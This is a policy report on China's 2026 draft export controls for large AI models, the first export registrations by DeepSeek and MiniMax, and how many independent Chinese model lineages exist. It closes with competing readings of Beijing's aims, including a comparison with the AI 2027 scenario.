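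China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important parts of people's livelihood or major public interests. Important data are one level less sensitive, and government departments decide which data qualify. An ordinary chatbot trained on websites and books should contain neither, but a model built for a hospital or power grid might.

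A large model counts as restricted if it meets any one of the three tests. The threshold for training operations is the hardest for Chinese developers to reach. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters the model uses at each step, multiplied by the number of tokens it trains on. By this estimate, DeepSeek's V3, which used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Ten thousand Nvidia H200 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed would need almost ten months to reach the threshold.

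Most large Chinese models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token, so their developers can add parameters without a proportional increase in computation. This makes it much less expensive to pass the threshold of 2 trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 is well above it.

The top-ten test depends partly on other companies' models, because the annex refers to a model's rank on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. A model with 300 billion parameters that ranks ninth would need a licence. If American laboratories released three better models the next month, it would drop to twelfth and no longer need one. For a small but strong model, the rule is therefore closer to a delay than a ban. The rule is also vague, because the same model can rank eighth on one evaluation and twentieth on another, and an unreleased model has no public rank.

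### Free, automatic, licensed or prohibited

The draft sets stricter or looser controls on an export depending on both the technology and how it leaves China. MOFCOM's spokesperson gave the main principle, which is that the controls apply when restricted technology moves out of China.

| Treatment | Cases |
|---|---|
| Outside the controls | Use of a restricted model through an API, app, website or hosted software; light versions that run on a user's own device; technology already public through open-source release or papers; AI technology below the thresholds |
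| Automatic licence | New open-source releases; data centres that a Chinese company builds and runs abroad; a restricted model on the company's own overseas cloud; chip manufacturing abroad; joint research using foreign resources; work on international standards |
| Ordinary licence | A restricted model on a foreign customer's servers; other sales or licensing of restricted technology |
| Prohibited | Models trained on core data; agents for the most sensitive state uses; malicious-code technology |

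Distinguishing services from transfers makes sense for security, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers can cut off a customer and never hands over the weights. The protection is incomplete, since a foreign competitor can still distill the model from its outputs.

The treatment of open-source releases is harder to explain on security grounds. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to install an unpublished top model on a German carmaker's servers, but it would get a licence almost automatically if it published the same model for everyone, including the carmaker. A ministry that cared only about keeping technology in China would do the opposite. The rule makes more sense if MOFCOM also wants foreign developers to build on Chinese models. The rule also gives companies a reason to publish, because a private foreign contract means more paperwork.

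### Publishing a new top model

Suppose a Chinese startup is about to publish the weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. The model uses 60 billion of them at a time and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, so training took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is less than a fifth of the computing threshold, but the model exceeds the parameter limit, so the draft list covers it.

The startup has to judge for itself whether its technology is covered, because MOFCOM leaves that to exporters. It should also check its training data, because a model with core data in it would be in the prohibited part of the final catalogue. In the meantime, the announcement requires only registration, even for technologies that the ministries intend to prohibit. Other laws on sensitive data still apply, though, and MOFCOM would be unlikely to welcome such an export.

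The startup then fills in the online form, giving MOFCOM the identity of the exporter and the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. The form suits the sale of a factory process better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and no price. The startup can publish once it has registered, and the announcement contains no waiting period or grounds for refusing a registration.

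After the final catalogue takes effect, the startup will need an automatic licence for its next model. According to the spokesperson, companies in this category will "basically" be able to export as soon as they declare. The word "basically" leaves officials some discretion, and the ministry has not promised a maximum processing time.

Once a startup publishes a model's weights, the controls no longer apply to them. A foreign cloud company can host them, and the startup can help a foreign bank install them. The startup would still need permission to send its unpublished training methods or any improved private version abroad. A startup unsure about these rules will probably register anyway, because its staff could face exit bans.

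### The first registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed their registrations within six days of the announcement, according to a post on 22 October by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. MiniMax confirmed its registration the next evening in a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, as reported in Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Stan writes that DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters, so the CCTV-linked account is the only source for its registration. Yuyuan Tantian probably had official information, but it also had a reason to show that the new rules were working smoothly.

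The English reports make the event sound more like an approval than the Chinese ones do. In Stan's translation, the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". In the Chinese wording relayed by Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), they completed the registration formalities and then carried out open-source release and overseas licensing. The Chinese wording fits the announcement better because registration confers no rights. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) also notes that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models.

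According to MiniMax's filing, the registration covers several recently released models and some that the company expects to release, so MOFCOM did not insist on examining each finished model just before publication. The registration may already have covered M4, which MiniMax launched in December.

MiniMax's shares rose more than 16 percent on 23 October, according to Eastmoney's *MiniMax：完成若干模型的开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The company published its filing only that evening, so investors were more likely reacting to the previous night's post. They seem to have considered an interruption of MiniMax's foreign business a real possibility.

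### A formality or a switch

The controls can be read as a light procedure that leaves every developer free to publish. Yuyuan Tantian supported this reading by pointing out that MOFCOM had explained what it would not control in more detail than what it would. Beijing also has a strong interest in open releases. Four of the five best open-weight models come from China, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, and stopping their publication would give up much of that lead. The ministries chose these rules even though they knew in July that they could choose much stricter ones.

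The other reading is that Beijing can now decide, model by model, who may publish. Before October, a developer could upload its weights without telling MOFCOM. Now the ministry learns of the most capable models in advance, and an official who dislikes a release has time to call the company. The licence is granted automatically, but MOFCOM could later end that for some models, such as those that are good at finding software vulnerabilities, while leaving large models on the same list.

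The ministries have used the catalogue this way before. In August 2020, two weeks after President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, they added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted part. The entry named no company, but it gave Beijing a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm. MOFCOM could use the large-model entry the same way if an American company tried to buy a Chinese developer's unpublished technology.

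For now, the controls work as a formality. MiniMax registered future models as a group, no company has reported a refusal, and both firms finished registering within a week. But this evidence covers only registration, and the automatic licences do not exist yet. The first difficult case may be an open-weight model that can carry out cyberattacks on its own. MOFCOM's spokesperson cited attacks on critical infrastructure as the main reason for the AI entries, so officials would find it hard to approve such a release automatically.

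Outsiders might not notice if officials blocked a company from releasing a model's weights. Developers can also keep weights private for commercial reasons, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025, long before the draft, so a single closed model would be weak evidence of state intervention. It would be more suspicious if a company announced an open release, cancelled it without explanation and continued to sell access online, or if several competitors stopped publishing weights in the same month.

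A selective ban on publication would be a weak tool for creating one champion. Officials could let DeepSeek publish and stop Moonshot from doing so, but this would hurt Moonshot much less than denying it chips, because it could still train new models and sell access to them at home and abroad.

### What closed weights would do to smaller developers

Open weights help Chinese developers learn from one another. Moonshot built Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on an architecture close to that of DeepSeek's V3, so it could avoid testing many other designs while still developing its own line of models. A startup with few chips gains more from this than ByteDance does, because it has less computing power for experiments that fail.

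If MOFCOM stopped the publication of top models, Chinese competitors would lose access to them as well as foreigners. Sharing a model inside China is not an export, but a developer cannot put a file on the open internet for Chinese users only. The developer could restrict downloads to people with verified Chinese identities, though somebody would probably leak the file. It would also have less reason to share the model, since doing so would help domestic rivals without gaining foreign users. The leading companies would keep their best ideas to themselves, and some followers would fall behind the frontier.

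Free models also discourage new lineages, because many companies no longer need to train their own. The huge number of Qwen derivatives shows how many prefer to adapt an existing model. Without free models, a few rich companies might start new lineages, but most would more likely pay for access to an existing model because training a competitive one is so expensive. On balance, closing weights would probably reduce the number of frontier lineages.

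Small developers also use open weights to find foreign customers. BOFIT describes a business plan in which a developer gives its model away to gain market share, then sells cloud and support services to the companies that build on it. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that developers can choose from dozens of models and that openness is among their top criteria. Alibaba can offer foreign companies an established cloud service whether or not its models are open, but a startup little known abroad would find it harder to get their attention with a closed model.

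The exemption for online services protects most of the revenue at stake. A hypothetical startup might earn $100 million a year abroad, with $90 million from online access and $10 million from installing models on customers' servers. A two-month wait for ordinary licences would delay only part of the $10 million. But if a third of its online customers found it through its open models, a ban on publishing them could eventually cost it $30 million a year. A similar loss would be serious for MiniMax, which earns most of its revenue abroad. The current draft should cause little of this damage, as long as automatic licences are granted without delay in practice.

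Smaller developers have a more immediate problem with data centres abroad. MOFCOM's examples of automatic licensing include computing centres that a Chinese company builds and runs itself, and models on a company's own overseas cloud, but do not mention rented machines. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have their own data centres abroad, while startups such as Moonshot reportedly train on chips that partners operate in Southeast Asia. Sending an unpublished restricted model to a partner's data centre might therefore need an ordinary licence. The clause on joint research with foreign resources may cover some of these arrangements, but a rental contract is not obviously joint research. If the final catalogue treated rented and company-owned data centres alike, startups would face shorter delays than under the draft, and large companies would no longer have an advantage that the ministries may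 not have intended.

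## How many independent model lineages China has

Probably seven Chinese organisations have a model lineage close to the country's best model, and five of them could pay for the next generation without new investors. Both numbers depend on the criteria used. A looser rule gives almost twenty developers, and the loosest gives more than a thousand.

### From filed services to trained models

The loosest rule counts every service that has completed filing with the CAC, which gave a total of 1,245 at the end of October 2026. Many of these services are far from the frontier. Qian found, for example, that Tongji University's civil engineering college had filed a model called CivilGPT, and an information centre in Guangxi had filed one for legal work between China and Southeast Asia. The registry also mixes models trained from scratch with fine-tuned ones, so it can't be used to identify lineages.

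A stricter count includes only organisations that train a large general-purpose language model from scratch and still maintain it. Gul names 15 companies with their own model families, but one of them, Baichuan, now seems to build on another developer's models. Removing Baichuan and adding the Shanghai AI Laboratory, China Telecom, China Mobile and the recruitment company Kanzhun gives a total of 18. This total could be off by several in either direction, since some firms reveal little about how they train their models and others may have been missed.

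### Developers near China's best model

A third rule keeps only developers whose current model scores within 20 points of China's best model on the Intelligence Index, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026). Version 5 of the index, launched on 27 October 2026, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general ability. Questions that are private or have hidden answers account for 60 percent of the score, which makes it harder for developers to train their models for the test.

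Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model at the launch, with 46 points. Claude Opus 5.5, from the American company Anthropic, led with 58. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, released in November, scored 43, according to TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Alibaba said the model beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks, as reported in Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

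The table gives recent Chinese models and their scores on version 5. The month is that of the release or of the first score.

| Developer | Model | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October | 46 |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | November | 43 |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 32 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | October | 32 |
| Kanzhun | Nanbeige4.3-33B | November | 20 |
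| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | September | – |
| Tencent | Hy4 | November | – |
| MiniMax | M4 | December | – |

Four developers pass with a margin of 20 points, but only Moonshot and Alibaba would pass with a margin of 10. The 20-point margin is generous, but a model's score depends heavily on how long it works on each task. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gains 20 points between its lowest and highest effort settings, so a developer that trails by that much isn't necessarily a generation behind.

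DeepSeek and Z.ai score below Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model in Anthropic's range, so calling them frontier developers is also generous. DeepSeek's score may understate what it can build, because the model scored was a "Flash" version, which usually means a smaller and cheaper one. The company's flagship in the spring was V4 Pro.

The order also changes with the task. FrontierCode 2.0, one part of the index, grades a model's code by whether a software project's maintainers would accept it. DeepSeek's model scored 28 percent on it and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 25.5 percent, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). On a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi scored 34 percent and DeepSeek 13 percent.

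Ordinary users see much smaller differences. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the technology site IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in the week to 22 November with 1,527 points, while Moonshot's older Kimi K3 ranked 22nd with 1,488, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max 26th with 1,484 and GLM-5.3 30th.

Under the standard formula for such ratings, a model that leads by d points wins 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes. Gemini's 39-point lead over Kimi K3 therefore means that users prefer its answer about 56 percent of the time. The vote between Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max would be almost even. This ranking would put all three Chinese developers in the same group, but it is a poor guide to how well models do difficult work that most users never try.

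Tencent probably belongs with the four. Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November, after the index launch. Two days later, Hy4 was the highest-ranked Chinese model and 13th overall on Arena's separate ranking for agents, which draws on more than 12,000 real work sessions, according to 凤凰网's *Arena最新榜单* (2026). Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* reports that an early version beat Kimi K3 in 51 percent of comparisons in a blind test and lost in 41 percent. A company's test of its own product deserves little weight alone, but the agent ranking is consistent with this result.

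Xiaomi is probably a sixth. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* gives Xiaomi's model of that name 46 points on the previous version of the index, which used different tests. The best models with published weights scored 32 when version 5 launched. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's weights are published, so it scored at most 32 if it was among the models tested. It needs at least 26 to be within the margin, and a lower score would be surprising because its predecessor was level with Moonshot's best model in April.

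ByteDance is harder to place because its best-known recent success outside China, Seedance, is a video model. But the company has the computing power and staff for a competitive language model, and leaving out the owner of Doubao would be odd. Counting it as the seventh lineage is a judgement that isn't based on a score.

MiniMax and Meituan are borderline cases. MiniMax's founder rated its new M4 only 50 out of 100. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 was popular when it came out in June, but several rivals have released new models since.

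Kanzhun is well outside the margin, though its result is impressive for a recruitment company. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Kanzhun's model level with an Alibaba model of similar size. Both are small enough to run on a good laptop.

### Who could pay for the next generation

A developer near the frontier this year may be unable to afford next year's model, because Chinese models are quickly getting larger. *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek released its first model with more than a trillion parameters in April 2026, about seven months after Alibaba did. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* reports that Tencent's researchers said in November their next model would be much bigger than Hy4.

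Suppose training a next-generation model takes 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in MOFCOM's draft export list. An Nvidia H200 running at 40 percent of its rated speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the final training run would take about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of 15 yuan per chip-hour, that costs 1.05 billion yuan. Developers also pay for experiments, failed runs and later training stages. If these cost five times as much as the final run, the total is 6.3 billion yuan, or about $940 million, excluding salaries.

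Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi could pay this from their other businesses, and DeepSeek has raised about 25 times this amount since June. These are the five developers with secure funding.

Moonshot and Z.ai would probably need new investors. Moonshot has no large business outside AI to cover its losses in a bad year. Z.ai and MiniMax can sell new shares in Hong Kong, and MiniMax would have to sell about 5 percent of the company at its June valuation. Investors have been eager to buy into Chinese AI, so all three may well raise the money. Still, the startup with the best model in China is more vulnerable than Xiaomi to investors losing interest.

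### Developers that entered and left

The leading group has changed quickly. In mid-2025, DeepSeek and Alibaba were the main developers pushing the Chinese frontier forward, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025). By the end of April 2026, Moonshot and Xiaomi shared first place among open-weight models, two points ahead of DeepSeek, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By October, Moonshot was well ahead of both Xiaomi and DeepSeek, despite DeepSeek's fame and its place in official meetings.

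The Information compares the three newcomers from other industries to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. The newcomers appear to be the game developer miHoYo, Xiaomi and Meituan, which are all listed in the article's keywords. Xiaomi and Meituan are already among the 18 organisations that train large models. MiHoYo would be the nineteenth if it completes a large model and keeps improving it.

Meituan published its first large model, LongCat-Flash, with 560 billion parameters, around the start of September 2025. Gul dates the company's entry later, to June 2026, when LongCat-2.0 came out. Meituan therefore took about nine months to get from its first large release to a model that ranked among the most used on OpenRouter.

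At least two startups, however, have stopped competing to develop frontier models. Qian reports that since early 2025, 01.AI has sold services to companies, built mainly on DeepSeek's models. Baichuan moved into medicine. Its medical model M2, published in August 2025, is a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so it belongs to Alibaba's lineage by the definition used here. Gul still lists Baichuan among companies with their own models.

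Two startups that relied on investors' money have left, and two companies with large existing businesses have entered, so the number of lineages has hardly changed. But more of them now belong to companies that can subsidise a model for years.

The sharp fall in the number of models at the Shanghai AI conference between 2025 and 2026 overstates the loss of independent lineages. Graylin and colleagues report that regional champions remain but consolidation is well advanced. Most of the 100 or more models shown in 2025 cannot have been frontier lineages, since China had only about 18 organisations training large models more than a year later and few are known to have stopped. An exhibitor that replaces its own fine-tuned model with DeepSeek's reduces the number on show without ending a lineage. Some companies may also have skipped the exhibition but stayed in business.

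### Shared designs, teachers and staff

The seven developers learn from one another and from the same American models, so they are less independent than they look. How much this matters depends on what they share.

Two models that share a design, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's V3, still belong to separate lineages, though a weakness in that design could affect both. Alibaba's Qwen line clearly has a separate origin, since Alibaba was developing it long before DeepSeek's breakthrough, as Stanford HAI notes.

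None of the seven is known to have started its current main model from another developer's weights, as Baichuan did with M2.

Distillation falls between sharing a design and reusing weights. A distilled model has its own parameters but learns from another model's answers, including the wrong ones. If several developers distil from the same model, their models can pick up the same mistakes without any contact between the companies. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter controls on chip exports, so it had reasons to publicise the accusation. If the accusation is true, Claude has influenced at least three Chinese lineages.

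Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) notes that all of China's frontier developers are within a two-hour flight of each other and that companies offer millions to hire rivals' researchers. Three of the six developers other than DeepSeek have hired its researchers, who may bring untested assumptions about safety as well as useful methods.

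Common shareholders such as Tencent could make mergers easier, but they do not make models technically alike.

A formula from survey statistics gives a rough estimate of how much independence is lost. If n lineages are all equally similar, their effective number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two. ρ is 0 if the failures are unrelated and 1 if they always happen together. With seven lineages, the effective number is about three if ρ is 0.2 and a little over five if ρ is 0.05. The value for Chinese models is unknown and probably differs by type of failure. For example, models with the same teacher might give the same wrong medical answer, while their resistance to hackers depends on each company's own safeguards.

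### How to detect common descent

The best public evidence that two models share a lineage is in their parameters. A tester can take the same layer from each model, treat it as a long list of numbers and measure how closely the two lists match, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. A lightly fine-tuned copy scores close to 1 against the original. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 parameters, or almost 17 million numbers, two unrelated lists typically score only about 0.0002 away from 0, so even a score of 0.1 would be very hard to explain by chance.

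A developer could try to hide a copy by reordering the units inside each layer. The model would work exactly as before, but the lists would no longer line up. Testers can get around this by comparing properties that do not depend on order, such as the spread of parameter values in each layer.

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared how the spread of certain parameters changed from layer to layer in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. It found a correlation of 0.927 and concluded that Huawei had built its model from Qwen. Huawei denied having started from another company's model. The correlation is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than a match between millions of parameters because it rests on a few dozen layers, and similar designs or training methods might produce similar patterns. Huawei is not one of the seven, so the dispute affects only the count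 of organisations that train from scratch.

If a developer keeps its weights private, testers have only the model's answers, but they can look for wrong answers it shares with another model. Suppose each model gets 30 percent of a set of questions wrong, and every question has three wrong options. If the errors are unrelated and spread evenly, both models will choose the same wrong option on 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3, or 3 percent, of the questions. If they do so on 15 percent, their errors are connected. The cause could be distillation or the same misleading websites in their training data, so testers should compare the result with models known to be unrelated.

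When a model introduces itself as Claude or ChatGPT, that is weak evidence of distillation, because the internet is full of text written by both. Different strengths are also weak evidence that two models were developed independently. Kanzhun's model and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B both score 20 on the index, but on a test of work in a computer terminal, Kanzhun's model scores 30 percent and Alibaba's scores 6 percent. Either separate training or heavy fine-tuning of a shared base model for terminal work would explain this difference.

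Training records would settle most cases because they show when a run started, which parameters it started from and what data it used. The CAC already collects some of this information through filing. If companies file honestly, it may be able to count China's lineages much more accurately than anyone outside the government.

### Why weaker developers drop out

The price of AI services fell before most startups could support themselves by selling them. According to Lin, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent in May 2024, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut theirs within days. After a 99 percent cut, a developer needs a hundred times as much use to earn the same revenue. In May 2026, DeepSeek announced that a 75 percent price cut for V4-Pro would be permanent, so a rival that matches the cut needs four times as much use. ByteDance can use cheap models to attract customers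 to its cloud business, but a startup with nothing else to sell has to ask its investors for more money.

Domestic demand has not made up for the low prices. Graylin reports that chatbots and general assistants earn little in China, though customers pay for video generation. Chinese laboratories increasingly depend on revenue from abroad, which favours developers that foreigners already know.

Training costs make this worse because a developer with a tenth of Alibaba's users needs roughly as much computation as Alibaba to train an equally good model. Once DeepSeek and Alibaba gave good models away, a weaker startup could stop training its own and still have something to sell. This explains 01.AI's decision well enough without assuming any pressure from officials.

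The chip shortage, which Washington and Beijing have both made worse, also hurts startups most because large companies can outbid them for the remaining chips.

No model developer is known to have exited because of a state order. 01.AI, the clearest case of an exit, turned to DeepSeek's models in early 2025, before the state held up H200 purchases, reportedly limited American investment or invested in DeepSeek, so none of these measures can have caused its exit. A private instruction remains possible, but nobody has reported one, and the company had good commercial reasons to stop.

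Timing is less helpful in explaining why some companies disappeared from the Shanghai exhibition, because they left in the same months that these measures appeared. But a company that fine-tuned someone else's model had little need for H200s, so price wars and free models are a more likely cause.

Some state decisions have instead kept developers going. Lin counts more than thirty provincial governments that back their own AI firms, often against Beijing's priorities. Anhui's development plan cites competition with other regions as the reason for its investments. Lin argues that Beijing's policies helped create the price wars, poaching and provincial rivalry, but that Beijing cannot fully control any of them.

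Future exits will be harder to interpret because the state now has more ways to apply pressure. If a startup runs out of money after a year of weak models, market forces are enough to explain its exit. State pressure would be a much more plausible explanation if a developer with cash, customers and a leading model suddenly stopped training and its researchers moved together to a rival.

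## One, a few or many: the competing readings of Beijing's aim

Commercial pressure explains the exits so far, so Beijing's aim cannot be inferred from the number of developers alone. Analysts disagree about that aim despite looking at much the same facts. Some think the state supervises many competitors, others that nobody plans the industry's structure, and a third group that the state is backing a select few. In a well-known forecast, all of China's leading developers merge into one national project.

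### Many developers under supervision

Yu's argument for "managed pluralism" starts from what the state builds. Under the "new infrastructure" programme, planners treat power plants and servers as one category and site them together. They also fund university departments and protect Chinese chip designers. A transmission line or a computer science graduate can serve any developer, so a government that funds them doesn't need to pick one. Even in chips, where Huawei is the clear favourite, Yu lists Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren and Alibaba as also benefiting from purchasing mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance.

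*China's AI Policies* counts 15 Chinese organisations that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters on Hugging Face since the start of 2025, compared with four in the United States and eight elsewhere. This exaggerates the contrast with the United States, because the strongest American developers keep their weights private. The count is better evidence that 15 Chinese organisations found the money and chips for a very large model and that nobody stopped them from publishing it. The survey also argues that Chinese competition law since the technology crackdown aims to keep digital markets open to challengers, and that industrial policy assumes many viable competitors.

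"Managed pluralism" fits almost any outcome, since it could describe twenty supervised developers or four. To be testable, the idea would have to include the claim that officials value the number of competitors and would act to protect it, for instance by blocking a merger between two leaders. Yu's evidence shows only that they tolerate competition. The argument from shared infrastructure is also weaker for scarce goods. Ten developers can use the same power grid, but an imported Nvidia chip that goes to ByteDance is unavailable to StepFun.

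### A free-for-all without a central plan

Qian calls the industry "a free-for-all, not a central plan". In the CAC's registry, private firms lead, developers pursue different markets rather than a single goal, and cities bid against one another for models. Hangzhou, for example, offers 50 million yuan for a foundation model trained on more than 10 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 1,500 times as much text, so the city will pay for models far behind the frontier. A planner who wanted to concentrate money on the best laboratories would be unlikely to offer this reward. Qian does not think markets alone run the industry, though, and worries that cash-strapped local governments are wasting money on it.

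Lin reaches a similar conclusion from the price wars and the poaching of researchers, and cites an official figure of 5,100 AI firms. Lin thinks market forces drive China's progress as much as state direction does.

But the registry does not record who gets advanced chips, which the state can ration without refusing any filings. Qian's data also end in November 2025, before the NDRC began to approve H200 purchases and before state investors put billions into DeepSeek.

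Some of the disorder also comes from Beijing. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* reports that the National AI Industry Investment Fund has matching requirements, so provinces that want central money usually have to commit their own. Local officials who have spent that money then need a success to show their superiors. Rivalry between provinces is therefore partly a tool of central policy, even if the centre does not control the result.

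American Affairs concludes, more cautiously than Qian, that the central government has not yet settled on a single approach and is indulging several. This would explain why one agency holds up chip purchases while another pays for computing. This reading is hard to test, however, because an undecided government looks much the same from outside as one deliberately keeping its options open.

### Backing for a select few

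Cheng wrote in May 2026 that state investment was turning the business of large language models from "a venture capital frenzy into a strategic national move". The Beijing researcher Wang Peng supported this reading by telling Cheng that state investors offer computing power, data and connections to industry as well as money. If they reserve these for the companies they own shares in, other developers will fall behind even without a state order to stop. The case for this reading has grown stronger since Cheng wrote, because state investors supplied more than a quarter of the money in DeepSeek's second funding round.

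One official target also supports this reading. In January 2026, MIIT and other agencies issued a plan for AI in manufacturing that aims to have three to five general-purpose industrial models at work in factories by 2027, according to American Affairs. This is the closest thing to an official number of models. It is an adoption goal and does not cap the number of developers, but it suggests that officials planning for AI in factories expect to need only a handful of models.

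However, state investors have mostly followed private ones. Moonshot had already raised more than $3.9 billion in 2026 when Cheng reported its new state shareholders. An investor who buys into whichever startups are doing well will end up with a select group, whether or not anyone in Beijing planned it. State shareholdings also leave out many frontier developers. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi can pay for their own models, so officials who wanted only a few developers would have to discourage some companies that don't need state funding.

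### One central project

Supporters of any reading can quote Xi Jinping's remarks at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. CCTV's *我国人工智能领域快速发展 为高质量发展注入新动能* (2025) reports that he called for using the strengths of the "new whole-of-nation system". The phrase recalls the state programmes that built China's first atomic bomb and satellite, and it leaves room for a single AI project. But in CSET's translation of the same session, Xi also asked for an innovation system "led by enterprises" and for overall planning of computing power.

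Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s New National System* makes the case that Beijing seeks strong central control. It reports that a 2025 intellectual property plan requires firms in major state projects to contribute their own technology to national pools and accept centralised arbitration. If officials declared frontier training such a project, DeepSeek and Moonshot might have to share the methods that now distinguish them, which would be a plausible first step toward a merger. So far the rule applies to firms that join state projects, and no leading developer is known to have put its training methods into a pool.

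If seven developers with 50,000 comparable chips each pooled them, they could run a training job seven times as large as any one of them could alone in the same time. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year, so the merged developer would jump ahead by roughly 15 months of growth. This gain would come only once, and the merged developer would lose the benefit of seven separate teams trying different ideas. Leaders who expected a long contest probably would not accept that trade, but they might if they thought a decisive breakthrough was a year or two away.

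*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a decision might come about. Published in April 2025, it follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, as they work toward superhuman AI. In the scenario, Chinese leaders realise in mid-2026 that they are losing the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work, and begin to nationalise AI research. The table compares the scenario's main claims about China in 2026 with events up to early December.

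| *AI 2027* on China in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The leader commits fully to an AI push and begins to nationalise research | Xi opened the Shanghai AI conference in July; no known order nationalises a developer |
| Companies share ideas at once and model weights by the end of the year | Many publish weights for everyone; no known scheme makes them share unreleased models |
| The best researchers merge over a year into a group led by DeepCent | Rivals still poach researchers from one another, and about seven lineages remain |
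| The state builds a protected site for data centres and researchers at the Tianwan nuclear plant | No such site is known; data centres are spread over eight hubs, and startups rent chips abroad |
| The group uses almost half of China's AI computing power and gets over 80 percent of new chips | ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s; Meituan trained on 50,000 Chinese chips |
| China has computing power equal to about 3 million Nvidia H100 chips | Official capacity in September equalled about 2.6 million, if the ministry counts 16-bit calculations |
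| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Moonshot's best model scored 46 on the Intelligence Index in October; the American leader scored 58 |

In their scenario, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated China's computing power at close to the official figure and correctly predicted that a chip shortage would hold back talented developers. Chi and Xu report that MiniMax's founder blamed the weaknesses of M4 on such a shortage and promised a stronger version soon. Kokotajlo and colleagues were also right that the leadership would pay much more attention to AI in mid-2026.

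The scenario was wrong about the merger. In June 2026, around when the scenario's companies start to share their ideas, Chang described Z.ai and DeepSeek each pushing into models with more than a trillion parameters. Officials responded to the growing importance of AI with investments, travel approvals and export registration, but the companies subject to these measures kept competing. In the scenario, alarm among the leaders leads directly to nationalisation. The events of 2026 suggest that Beijing can tighten control considerably without nationalising the companies.

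The scenario's information-sharing scheme and protected site were both due in 2026 and have not appeared, but its prediction of an eventual merger could still be right if the scenario is only early. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that much of their work was guesswork, and they had the merger take about a year, finishing in 2027. According to a trader's comment on a forecasting site, two of them said in a December 2025 update that they now expected similar events to begin around 2029 or 2030.

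Few other forecasts quantify the chance of a merger. On Manifold's *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, a play-money prediction market, traders put the chance that the Communist Party would nationalise AI research by the end of 2026 at 13 percent in October 2025 and 9 percent in March 2026. The drop probably reflects just the shorter time left before the deadline, since a constant monthly risk would have produced about the same fall. Only a few dozen people traded, so the figures show little more than that interested amateurs considered the event unlikely.

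Taking control of one dangerous model would be easier than merging all the companies that might build one. *China's Mythos Moment*, from ChinaTalk, imagines what might happen if a Chinese developer, Z.ai, matched Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its hacking ability. Z.ai might publish the model or offer it to selected companies first. At the other extreme, the model would stay inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders would hear only rumours. Z.ai would then lose control of one product, while Alibaba and Moonshot could continue training their own models. ChinaTalk adds that in reality such a model might come from any of several laboratories, which is a reason for Beijing to keep more than one.

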